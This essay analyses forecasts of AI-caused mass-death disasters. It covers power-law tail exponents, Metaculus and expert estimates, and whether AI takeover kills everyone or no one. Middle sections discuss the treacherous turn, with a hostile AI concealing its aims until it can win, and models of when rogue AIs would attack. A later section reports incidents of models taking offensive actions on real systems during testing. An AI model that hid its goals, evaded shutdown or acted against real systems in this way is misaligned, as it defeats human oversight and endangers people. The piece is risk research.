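The exponent needs checking before anyone chooses between the forecast and the power law. It comes from *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022), which reports a review of six papers and one book that fitted power laws to battle deaths per war. The estimates ranged from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60.

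These are density exponents. Clare and Martin define α by the formula P(x) ∝ x^(−α), where P(x) is the probability of an event of size x, not of size x or more. They call 1.60 low because most empirical power laws have values between 2 and 3, which is the range Clauset and colleagues give for the density exponent. They also write that a power law with α below 2 has an infinite mean, which is true if α is a density exponent. For a tail exponent, the boundary is 1.

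Other studies of wars give similar values under the same convention. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports 1.53 for large wars between states, and *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars.

Estimates that Clare and Martin quote from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller support the same conclusion. He gives any given war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people, which is about 17 times less likely. If the Second World War killed 65 million people, the larger of these wars would kill about 62 times as many people as the smaller, and the tail exponent α is 0.68. Counting only the roughly 17 million soldiers who died in battle gives an α of about 0.5. If α were 1.60, the larger war would be more than 700 times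 less likely than the smaller, using the 65 million figure.

Grilo's own post *Can a war cause human extinction?* quotes these figures and inserts "at least" before both death tolls, which makes them exceedance probabilities. Still, the confusion is understandable. Clare and Martin explain their exponent by saying that an event twice as large is 2^α times less likely, which is true of events of exactly a given size but sounds like a claim about events of at least that size. A comment under their post suggested calling the exponent a "tail index", the name Grilo uses in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* for the exponent of the exceedance probability.

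A density exponent of 1.60 corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.60. About 25% of disasters then grow at least tenfold, instead of 2.51%, and Grilo's division becomes 0.06 / 0.251 ≈ 0.24. A 24% figure for the loss of a tenth of humanity within ten years is alarming but not impossible. Strictly, 0.24 is the expected number of such events, and the chance of at least one is 21%.

### What the challenge still shows

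The corrected exponent removes the contradiction at the 10% threshold but not at extinction. Extinction would kill about 8,300 times as many people as a million-death disaster, so even a modest α implies many disasters of the smaller size.

| Tail exponent α | Expected disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity in ten years | Chance of at least one | Expected disasters that kill at least 1 million people in ten years |
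|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 14% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 21% | 13 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 45% | 500 |
| 1.6 | 2.39 | 91% | 110,000 |

*Each row assumes 0.06 expected extinctions in ten years.*

The figure for a 10% loss exceeds 1 only when α is above 1.22. But at α = 0.6, someone who gives extinction a 6% chance within a decade should expect about 13 AI disasters in that decade that each kill at least a million people, or more than one a year. No AI disaster has yet come close to that size. A defender of the single-curve view could reply that the dangerous systems don't exist yet and that all 13 disasters would fall in the last few years of the decade, but then they would come every few months.

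So Grilo's challenge still holds after the correction, but in a weaker form. Someone who wants to keep both the 6% and a single curve needs an α of about 0.3 or less, which puts the expected number of million-death disasters below one. That α is close to the 0.18 to 0.27 implied by the main calculation from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. But it is also about half the exponent for wars or less, so history provides little support for the AI curve, which no longer resembles the curves that were supposed to justify it.

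### From small malfunctions to extinction

Grilo also extrapolated from small disasters to large ones. A power law fitted to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes human extinction before 2100.

Grilo gave Dickens the result without the calculation. The most likely inputs are the two Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions before 2032, and a simple fit to them gives a similar result. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* recorded their probabilities as 80% for the smaller event and 25% for the larger. If we treat the questions as being only about 100 and 1,000 deaths, these probabilities correspond to 1.61 and 0.29 expected events, and α is 0.75. Extending the line to 8.3 billion deaths, and the same yearly rate to 2100, gives a probability of about 0.002%.

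A result like this is extremely sensitive to its inputs. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance to the larger event, in a question about 1,000 deaths. Replacing the original 25% with that figure lowers α to 0.50 and raises the chance of extinction a hundredfold, to about 0.2%. The dollar thresholds matter just as much. If forecasters were thinking about damage, and deaths rise in proportion to damage, the original 80% and 25% imply an α of 0.33 and an extinction risk of about 1.7%.

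Dickens made a more general version of this objection. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the model that gives 0.004% and assigns the remaining 1% to Dickens's estimate of 30%. The combined probability is about 0.3%, roughly 75 times Grilo's figure, and nearly all of it comes from Dickens's estimate. Dickens added that uncertainty about α raises the estimate even within the power-law model. Averaging the results for α = 0.75 and α = 0.50 gives 0.11%, almost entirely from the lower exponent.

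*AGI catastrophe and takeover* shows how much such estimates depend on the starting point. One of its calculations extrapolates from "critical" incidents with existing AI systems to eight billion deaths and gives probabilities from zero to 0.104%, with a weighted average of about 0.07%. The post calls the fit tenuous and poor. Another calculation, based on inventions that once seemed threatening, gives a weighted average chance of extinction of 3.94%. That estimate is also weak, because no invention has ever caused human extinction and the result depends heavily on the statistical assumption used to make up for the lack of cases.

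Grilo had earlier reached a much higher estimate. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo 2022) started from Metaculus forecasts of large catastrophes, which implied a 9.6% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity this century, including a 7.2% chance that it would kill more than 95%. Grilo combined these with guesses about whether the survivors could recover, many of them from the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, and reached a 2.84% chance of extinction, 710 times the later 0.004%. The later estimate covers only malfunctions, but the two differ mainly because the earlier one started from large catastrophes and the later one from smaller disasters.

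In the 2022 forecasts, Metaculus users gave AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology almost the same chance of killing more than 10% of humanity. But they expected about 75% of such AI catastrophes to kill more than 95% of humanity, compared with 9% for synthetic biology and 4% for nuclear war. The implied exponents over this range are 0.13 for AI, 1.1 for synthetic biology and 1.4 for nuclear war, so the curve for AI is much flatter than the other two.

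The 0.13 is unreliable, however. Grilo noticed that the same forecasts made the loss of more than 95% of humanity less likely from all causes combined than from AI alone, which is impossible. The share of AI catastrophes expected to kill at least 95% had also fallen to 22% by August 2025, which implies an α of 0.67, close to the exponent for wars. Within three years, the website's forecasts had gone from being strong evidence against an ordinary curve to being roughly consistent with one, at least above the 10% threshold.

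The single curve still doesn't connect the small forecasts to the large ones. Extending the line through the 80% and 25% forecasts to 830 million deaths gives about a 0.01% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. In October 2024, one of Samotsvety's forecasters cited a Metaculus figure of 5%, more than 400 times higher. Some of the gap could come from misuse, which the malfunction questions exclude. But a mixture of two kinds of event would produce a curve like this, steep among small disasters and much flatter above them.

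### Whether the tail thins near the ceiling

In reply to Dickens, Grilo argued that a power law probably overstates the chance of extinction, because real distributions of deaths fall faster than a power law as the toll approaches the whole population. Under a pure power law, a toll of eight billion is as likely to grow to 16 billion as a toll of four billion is to grow to eight billion, even though only about eight billion people are alive.

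If Grilo is right, the 0.004% figure is too high. The challenge to Dickens also becomes stronger, because a thinner tail means more 10% losses for each extinction. An exponent of 1.60 might be right for the last tenfold step, from a 10% loss to extinction, but it would then be an assumption about the ceiling rather than a finding from the war studies.

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* gives evidence for the thinning. Grilo took annual conflict deaths between 1400 and 2000 as a share of world population, and fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. The fit to the worst 48% of years gave an annual extinction risk of about one in 10,000. The fit to only the worst 32 years gave about one in 100 billion, because the curve falls abruptly once annual deaths exceed about 0.1% of humanity.

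This may be weak evidence about a global catastrophe. The worst year in the data killed just under 1% of humanity, so the curve bends well below the 10% threshold, and there are no conflict data at that threshold. Annual figures also split up long wars, which makes the tail look thinner than it would if each war counted once. For example, a war that kills 3% of humanity over six years appears as six years of about 0.5%.

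The worst years are not independent observations either. Most of the deadliest fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, which Grilo attributes to the Thirty Years' War, so a sample of 32 years may contain only a few separate wars. Those years rank highest only because Grilo multiplied the recorded deaths by eleven or twelve to correct for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, supplied this correction and described it as little better than a wild guess. Without it, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

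Grilo acknowledges that dragon-kings could make the far tail flatter than a power law, but answers that it could equally well be steeper. The direction depends on what stops a disaster from growing. A war may end because governments give up or armies run out of soldiers, and limits like these could make the tail steeper long before everyone is dead. A pathogen or an AI system that could kill 16 billion people would be limited only by the number of people alive, 8.3 billion. All the probability above that number would then count as extinction, and the curve would end in a spike.

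## The view that AI takeover kills nearly everyone or no one

Dickens expects superintelligent AI to kill either nearly everyone or no one, which puts a spike of this kind at the top of the scale. Dickens could think of a few ways for AI to kill about a tenth of humanity. For example, a country might give an autonomous AI control of its nuclear weapons, and the AI might bomb several cities. But Dickens considered these much less likely than a superintelligence that decides to kill everyone.

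Dickens's estimates of 6% for extinction and 0.1% for a lesser catastrophe add up to a 6.1% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity. They imply a tail exponent of about 0.007 between 830 million and 8.3 billion deaths, compared with about 0.6 for wars. Dickens agreed that power laws often fit the combined deaths from many different causes, and objected only to using one for a cause with two possible outcomes.

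### Why few takeovers would stop halfway

John Clark Levin made a detailed case for a similar view in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Those figures imply an α of about 0.05 for death tolls between 1% and 99% of humanity.

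Levin's main reason for this view is that people would fight back. Either they would defeat the AI early, or the AI would have a motive to remove them as a threat, and few outcomes in between would be stable. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals limit deaths in an epidemic until too many patients arrive, and an army protects its civilians until it loses. Levin compares takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill around a third or half of the passengers.

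The comparison holds only if the AI's means of killing reach everyone, because passengers share a single impact while people live on every continent. Levin expects they would, since a superintelligence whose power grows exponentially could soon be able to kill far more people than exist. Levin's categories also don't rule out most of the mid-sized range. A disaster that killed 50 million people would fall within the 63%, because one percent of humanity is 83 million.

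Others expect many people to survive a takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would take probably less than a billionth of the resources a victorious AI could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for humans might be enough for it to spare them. Greenblatt puts the chance of such concern at perhaps 85%. A commenter under the post put it at no more than 10% to 15%, and this difference accounts for most of the disagreement about extinction. Levin, who expects some rogue systems to act irrationally instead of weighing trade-offs, puts average deaths after a takeover at about 89%.

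In 2023, Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one, so about half of takeovers would kill most people. (He gave another 9% chance that most humans die in other ways soon after powerful AI arrives, such as in a more destructive war.) He still distinguished takeover from mass death in September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted his warning that, without better alignment, people will permanently lose control of superintelligence and "most people could die". Historical comparisons suggest an even wider gap. Using reference classes for advanced AI, Freitas Groff (2023) found average probabilities of 16% to 26% for AI control over the resources that humans now hold, but only 0.03% to 4% for extinction by 2070.

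These estimates are good reasons to doubt that takeover kills everyone, but they give much weaker support for the single curve. A takeover that kills half of humanity still causes about five times the deaths needed to count as a global catastrophe, and its cause is different from that of a power grid failure. Partial takeovers would make the two kinds of event harder to separate only if they often killed between one million and 830 million people, and Levin, Greenblatt and Christiano give no separate figure for that range.

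### Why a hostile system might wait

A failed takeover could fall in that range. The usual reply is that a capable AI with hostile aims would not attempt a takeover until it could win. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A weak AI cooperates, and does so better as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Grey and Segerie argue that an AI would defeat its own purpose if it revealed hostile goals while people could still shut it down or modify it.

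The turn does not require a long-held plan. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to give helpful answers and make money. Later the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The AI was not pretending earlier, so even a perfect lie detector would have found no deception.

Bostrom also describes ordinary accidents before a takeover, such as a driverless truck that crashes or a military drone that fires on civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. If that story is right, small disasters could become less frequent while a takeover becomes more likely.

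In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it in time. They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They accept that AI could cause large disasters, including a terrorist attack with a bioweapon designed by AI, but expect these to come from much less capable systems. A Lawfare article about the book replies that nobody has settled whether a hostile AI would succeed, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

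The forum writer titotal thinks a lot could happen before then. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), titotal argues that the timing of the first attack depends on the most overconfident AI. In the simplest model, 1,000 hostile AIs each estimate how long they must prepare to have, say, an 80% chance of winning. The true answer is ten years, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack usually comes after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, it comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. The first attacker has a decent chance of being ready only when the number of AIs is down to three.

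The result depends on how many independent guesses there are. If each system is as likely to guess too high as too low, the chance that none strikes early is 0.5^n for n systems, which is one in eight for three and about one in a thousand for ten. But copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake, so a million copies of three models may amount to three guesses. titotal counts successive versions of a model as separate AIs, which is fair only if retraining changes their errors.

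A careful AI could also allow for its own overconfidence and wait for a larger margin. titotal replies that some won't, and that none can wait forever, because people may shut them down or a rival AI may overtake them. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that developers retrain and replace models so often that a system may not expect to keep its goals until it is strong enough to win, in which case it has less to gain by waiting. Levin's irrational AIs are also a problem for the waiting argument, because a deluded system might kill more people if it were powerful but has no particular reason to hold back while it is weak.

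The waiting argument is stronger if AI progress is fast. titotal concedes that the model fails if an AI goes from harmless to world-destroying very quickly. It also fails in a version where takeover is so hard that the earliest systems think they need about 100 years to prepare, while systems built 50 years later need only one. The later systems, whose estimates are accurate, then attack before the overconfident early ones are ready. When titotal reduced the 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

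Joseph Carlsmith takes a position between the two in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He expects weaker systems to misbehave in ways that people will catch and correct. But such incidents should become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will notice, whether or not the systems' aims have improved. The period of open misbehaviour could be very short if an AI learns why power is useful at about the same time as it learns the consequences of getting caught. Still, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that AI systems seeking power would do more than $1 trillion of damage, assuming the earlier steps of the argument hold, and treated takeover as a further step that might not follow.

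Even if titotal is right about early attacks, the attacks may be too small to affect the curve above a million deaths. In titotal's illustrative story, the failed attempts kill dozens of people, then several thousand in an outbreak, then hundreds more, after which governments ban most AI development. To cause a mid-sized disaster, a system must be strong enough to kill a million people but too weak to take over. Nobody knows how wide that range is. Redwood Research's notes suggest that it would be wider with many competing rogue AIs, because one of them might gain from mass deaths even without taking over.

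Few studies have tested the waiting argument directly. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn by training simple agents in environments that rewarded one. The agents never developed the behaviour on their own, although the researchers could easily train something similar into them on purpose. This is weak evidence against the idea that the behaviour arises readily, but the argument is about systems that understand their situation, and these agents were much simpler.

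### The two causes as a mixture

The view becomes easier to compare with the single curve when written as a mixture. Let N be the expected number of ordinary AI disasters in a decade that kill at least a million people. These include misuse, accidents and failed takeovers, and their death tolls follow a power law with exponent α. Separately, let q be the probability of a takeover that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If both risks are small, the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade is approximately

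q + N × 830^(−α)

If q is 5%, N is 0.1 and α is 1, ordinary disasters contribute 0.1/830, or about 0.012 percentage points, and the total is 5.01%. The contribution is larger if ordinary disasters have a heavier tail. It is 0.18 percentage points at α = 0.6, the approximate exponent for wars, and 2.6 percentage points at α = 0.2, which is no longer negligible compared with q.

The 5% is only an illustration, and some people who work on the problem give higher estimates. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

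In this example, takeovers make up about a third of expected AI events that kill at least a million people. Someone who believed the mixture and knew only that an AI disaster had killed at least a million people should therefore put the chance that it was a global catastrophe at about one in three. Under a single curve with α = 1, the chance would be 1 in 830.

### What ten quiet years would teach

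Suppose that two forecasters both give a global catastrophe a 5% chance in the coming decade. One believes in a single curve with α = 0.5 and so expects about 1.5 AI disasters of at least a million deaths. The other believes in the mixture above. Both are unsure of the true rates and give each rate an exponential prior distribution, which treats low rates as more probable than high ones. With this prior, a forecaster who expected m events in a decade and saw none should expect m/(1 + m) in the next decade. If the decade passes without a disaster of at least a million deaths, the first forecaster's expected number of such disasters falls from 1.5 to 0.6 for the next decade, and the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 5% to about 2%.

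| Mid-sized disasters in the first decade | Chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade, single curve | Chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 4.8% |

*Both forecasters start at 5%, keep α fixed and see no global catastrophe in the first decade.*

The mixture forecaster's estimate drops slightly because ten years pass without a takeover; the absence of mid-sized disasters has almost no effect on it. Whether it should drop even that much is debatable, since no forecaster would be left to raise the estimate after a takeover that killed everyone. The contrast with the single-curve forecaster is larger if the curve is steeper. With α = 1, a single-curve forecaster who starts at 5% must expect more than 40 disasters of a million deaths in the decade, and ten years without one would cut the estimate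 to about 0.12%.

Ten quiet years are also evidence about which forecaster is right. Their probability was about 40% under the single curve and 86% under the mixture. Someone who began evenly split should end up about 68% confident in the mixture, with an overall estimate of 3.9%. A quiet decade is therefore less reassuring than it would be under the single curve alone, because it also makes that curve less likely to be right.

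In practice, the two causes are unlikely to be completely separate. If careless companies and weak rules lead to both ordinary disasters and takeovers, five mid-sized disasters should also raise q, and the right-hand column would vary more.

The bigger difficulty for the mixture view is that so little evidence can lower q. Anyone who accepts the waiting argument expects safe and hostile systems alike to behave well, so years of good behaviour by capable systems would do little to lower their estimate. Carlsmith argues that people would need a deep understanding of a system's objectives, because good test results alone may be much weaker evidence of them than developers would like. That may well be true, but for now people have to estimate q by judgment.

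### Loss of control in degrees

In the mixture, takeover either happens or doesn't. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describe loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and selected the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost for. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop).

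The result is a scale with three levels. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to end, perhaps requiring great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction. The other eight include two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war.

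The all-or-nothing view leaves out bounded loss of control, and a pandemic or a war could easily kill a million people. But Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and finding eight scenarios in the literature doesn't show how likely they are. They also note that extinction is unusually easy to put a monetary cost on, which may have given it too large a share of the 12.

They also used the same cost estimate for severity and for persistence, so the most severe scenarios automatically rank as the most persistent. The ranking therefore can't show whether an AI might do enormous damage and still be easy to stop, or do little damage and be impossible to stop. A system that evaded shutdown for years but killed few people would be good evidence against an all-or-nothing outcome.

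Defenders of the mixture can accept the bounded cases and count them as ordinary disasters, arguing that they come from systems too weak to take over. The disagreement is then about how death tolls change as systems become stronger. If the death toll rises smoothly with capability, bounded disasters should occur across the whole range up to 830 million deaths. If containment works until it suddenly fails, as Levin expects, few disasters will be near the top of that range.

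### Small unintended actions on real systems

In 2026, AI systems took unintended actions on real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an incident during OpenAI's testing involved access to internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed or reduced the model's usual safeguards for the test. Experts said the incident was far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers fear.

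In September, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models acted against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It judged the actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never coordinated with other agents or tried to hide their actions. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

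This is what people who expect early failures would predict for the lower end of the curve. Systems far from capable of takeover have already visibly crossed boundaries, and more capable ones could do the same with worse results. A commenter on *Preparing for a warning shot* saw the OpenAI incident as the kind of public, non-catastrophic misalignment that the post described.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued in 2025 that such signs appear in their least worrying form, from systems too weak to be dangerous. The Claude models were pursuing an assigned task, so the incidents did not test whether a system with hostile aims would wait. Having nothing to conceal would easily explain the models' lack of concealment. An intrusion that kills nobody also can't help estimate how death tolls are distributed.

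Later generations of AI could provide better evidence. If titotal is right that hostile systems are common, failed attempts should continue and become more serious as the systems improve. Carlsmith expects them to become rarer. A growing series of failed attempts would therefore count against the waiting argument, but a decline would be only weak evidence for it, because better alignment would also make failed attempts rarer.

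## The view that most AI disasters will come without loss of control

Many researchers expect most AI disasters to come from people who use AI as a weapon, or from wars, epidemics and infrastructure failures that AI makes more likely or more severe. An AI system could help kill a million people in these ways while working perfectly and having no aims of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended, and that a system with little autonomy can still do severe harm.

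A takeover requires a system that is very capable, has aims its makers did not intend, and can defeat everyone who tries to stop it. Weaker systems can be useful enough to help a malicious person engineer an epidemic, so disasters of this kind should become possible earlier. Better alignment may not do much to prevent them. If an aligned system is one that tries to do what its operator wants, it will try to help a terrorist who operates it.

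Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one malicious or reckless group can be enough to cause devastation. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world, killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a similar group with AI assistance could do far worse.

Wars and epidemics have killed millions of people without AI, so AI could cause disasters of that size just by making them somewhat more frequent or more deadly. If AI doubled the number of wars of every size, the power-law curve would move up but its exponent α would stay the same. α would also stay the same if AI made every war ten times as deadly, and the number of wars above any given death toll would rise by a factor of 10^α, which is about four for wars (α ≈ 0.6). AI disasters would then have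 the same exponents as older hazards, and history would be a reasonable guide to them. This would not hold if AI increased the frequency of the largest events most, for example by making it possible to design pathogens worse than any natural one.

In several classifications of AI catastrophes, loss of control makes up a minority of the categories. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could kill almost everyone by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals, or the AI itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six risks, two of which are loss of control. But the share of categories that involve loss of control doesn't show how probable it is.

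### The 2023 scenario model

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates probabilities on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. AGI here means AI that can do any economically valuable cognitive task as well as a human professional.

The post bases its estimate of the overall risk on Metaculus forecasts. In May 2023, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% over some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that such a catastrophe would be due to an AI failure. Multiplying these gives 17%. The post divides this by 65%, a probability of AGI by 2070 based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and gets 26%.

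Four variables divide that 26% into scenarios:

- whether competition to build AI is intense or mild
- whether AI capabilities advance quickly or slowly
- whether one AI system becomes dominant or several exist together
- whether the AI is aligned with its operators

This makes sixteen combinations. For example, the path through intense competition (60%), a fast advance (50%), several systems (40%) and misalignment (80%) has a probability of 9.6%. For each combination, the writers guessed how likely the catastrophe was to involve loss of control. Their guesses ranged from 1%, for a single aligned system that develops slowly under mild competition, to 70%, for the path just described. Weighted by the probability of each combination, the guesses average 35%, so 65% of catastrophes would happen without loss of control.

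That split partly reflects the assumptions behind the estimate. The estimate assigns 36% of the weight to futures with aligned AI and, in every combination, attributes at least 30% of the catastrophes to causes other than loss of control. If aligned systems rarely escape control, these two assumptions alone put more than half of all catastrophes outside loss of control.

The last step is to estimate the chance of recovery. The writers thought a catastrophe without loss of control had a 20% to 55% chance of being unrecoverable, depending on the combination, compared with up to 80% for one with loss of control. They expected people who still controlled a misaligned system to have some way to limit the damage.

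| Outcome, given AGI by 2070 | Loss of control | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Unrecoverable catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

*Some totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.*

About 63% of the loss-of-control catastrophes are unrecoverable, compared with 35% of the others. But the others are nearly twice as likely, so each group accounts for about half of the unrecoverable ones.

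The 26% comes from a question about losing at least a tenth of the population, so every event in the table is a global catastrophe, including the recoverable ones. The 10.9% is the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least about 830 million people and leaves a civilization that can rebuild. The model has no figure for disasters that kill a million. If the death tolls of AI disasters without loss of control followed a power law with the same exponent as wars, the 16.9% would imply about ten such disasters of at least a million deaths by 2100.

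On this view, mid-sized disasters would also be better evidence of the total risk than they would be if most of the risk came from takeover. In the earlier example with a separate 5% chance of takeover and α = 1, doubling the number of ordinary disasters barely changed the total risk. Here, halving the rate of disasters without loss of control would cut the total risk from 26% to about 18%.

### Problems with the model's inputs

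I trust the direction of this result more than the numbers. The writers used point estimates throughout, and they warn that using probability distributions might change the result and that they had too little time to stress-test their claims. The Metaculus forecasts later fell to 35% and 30%, which lowers the starting risk from 26% to 16% and the unrecoverable risk without loss of control from 6.0% to 3.7%.

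Dividing by 65% assumes that AI never causes a global catastrophe in a world without AGI by 2070. That assumption is questionable in an argument about misuse, because misuse doesn't require AGI.

A more serious problem is that the 46% may not fully cover AI-assisted epidemics. Metaculus asked about an AI failure, and its users assigned most of the remaining probability to nuclear war and biological risks, so some of them may have counted an AI-assisted epidemic as biological. If so, the 46% was mostly about loss of control, and the model assigns 65% of it to causes that the forecasters had counted elsewhere.

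The model's definition of loss of control is also unusual, because it includes accidental escalation by automated military systems even if those systems never resist anyone. "Everything else" includes permanent totalitarianism and futures that fall short of humanity's potential, neither of which has to kill anybody. Moving the military accidents to "everything else" would raise the 65%, and removing the non-lethal futures would lower it.

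The writers take some comfort from a comparison with Metaculus. They multiply the 17% by 68%, the forecast share of AI catastrophes that would reduce the population by at least 95%, and get 12%, which is close to their own 11.7%. But their figure, unlike the Metaculus one, assumes AGI by 2070. With that assumption, the Metaculus figure would be about 18%.

Even so, the risk without loss of control is hard to dismiss. If loss of control caused 65% of the catastrophes, other causes would still have a 9% chance of producing a global catastrophe and a 3% chance of producing an unrecoverable one.

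### What experts expect first

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel considered a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, and then by transport accidents and deliberate weaponization of AI by people.

None of these routes requires loss of control, but they differ greatly in how many people they could kill. A transport accident will not kill a million people. Deliberate weaponization could if the weapon is a pathogen, but it is in the least likely group. We are therefore likely to learn little about the largest AI disasters from the first major one.

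The scenario model has almost the opposite emphasis, mainly on engineered pandemics and nuclear war. When a commenter objected that it ignored cyberattacks, its writers conceded that they had not thought about them. The different thresholds explain much of the difference in emphasis. Cyberattacks could plausibly cause $100 billion in damage, but it is much less obvious how they could kill a tenth of humanity.

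At a higher level of harm, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, a category limited to deliberate human use of AI, and about 17% for misalignment. With pragmatic safeguards, the figures were 12% and 9%. About 27% of the experts named weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest concerns, more than named any other risk. These results only slightly favour the view that misuse is the larger danger, because the 21% has a confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% and includes cyberattacks that are catastrophic only in cost.

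### Why such disasters might stop short of extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would try to.

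The team judged that using all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too dispersed and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. A combination of them might be almost 100% lethal, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The clearest threat came from industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred megatons of these gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, though the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, is unclear on how AI would be instrumental in this.

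The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

Most disasters without loss of control lack the first of these, the objective of causing extinction. Criminals who attack a power grid usually want money, a government at war usually wants its enemy to surrender, and nobody intends a software error. The people responsible have reasons to stop once they get what they want or the harm starts to reach them. A person could have the objective, since the report's condition, as The Sociable quotes it, is that some "actor" must be seeking extinction. But a human group that wanted everyone dead would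 have to keep working while its own members and suppliers were dying.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world would have no reason to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or take billions of years to kill everyone. This is a reasonable reply about takeover, but it doesn't apply to a terrorist attack or a war in which people remain in charge. If both arguments are right, then as death tolls approach all of humanity, the probability of loss-of-control disasters falls much more slowly than that of other AI disasters.

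The RAND study is weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because Vermeer's team set aside anything short of extinction. They calculated that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, enough to revive the species. Such a pathogen would still kill about ten times as many people as the 10% threshold requires. The study is therefore mainly about how a death toll could rise from 830 million to 8.3 billion, and it gives no probability for that.

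### How a disaster could pass 10% without anyone intending it

With a pathogen, the attacker's aims may matter only at the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that biological agents, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, can copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a worldwide calamity. Deaths need to double fewer than ten times to go from a million to 830 million, a tenth of humanity, and in an epidemic none of those doublings requires another decision by the attacker.

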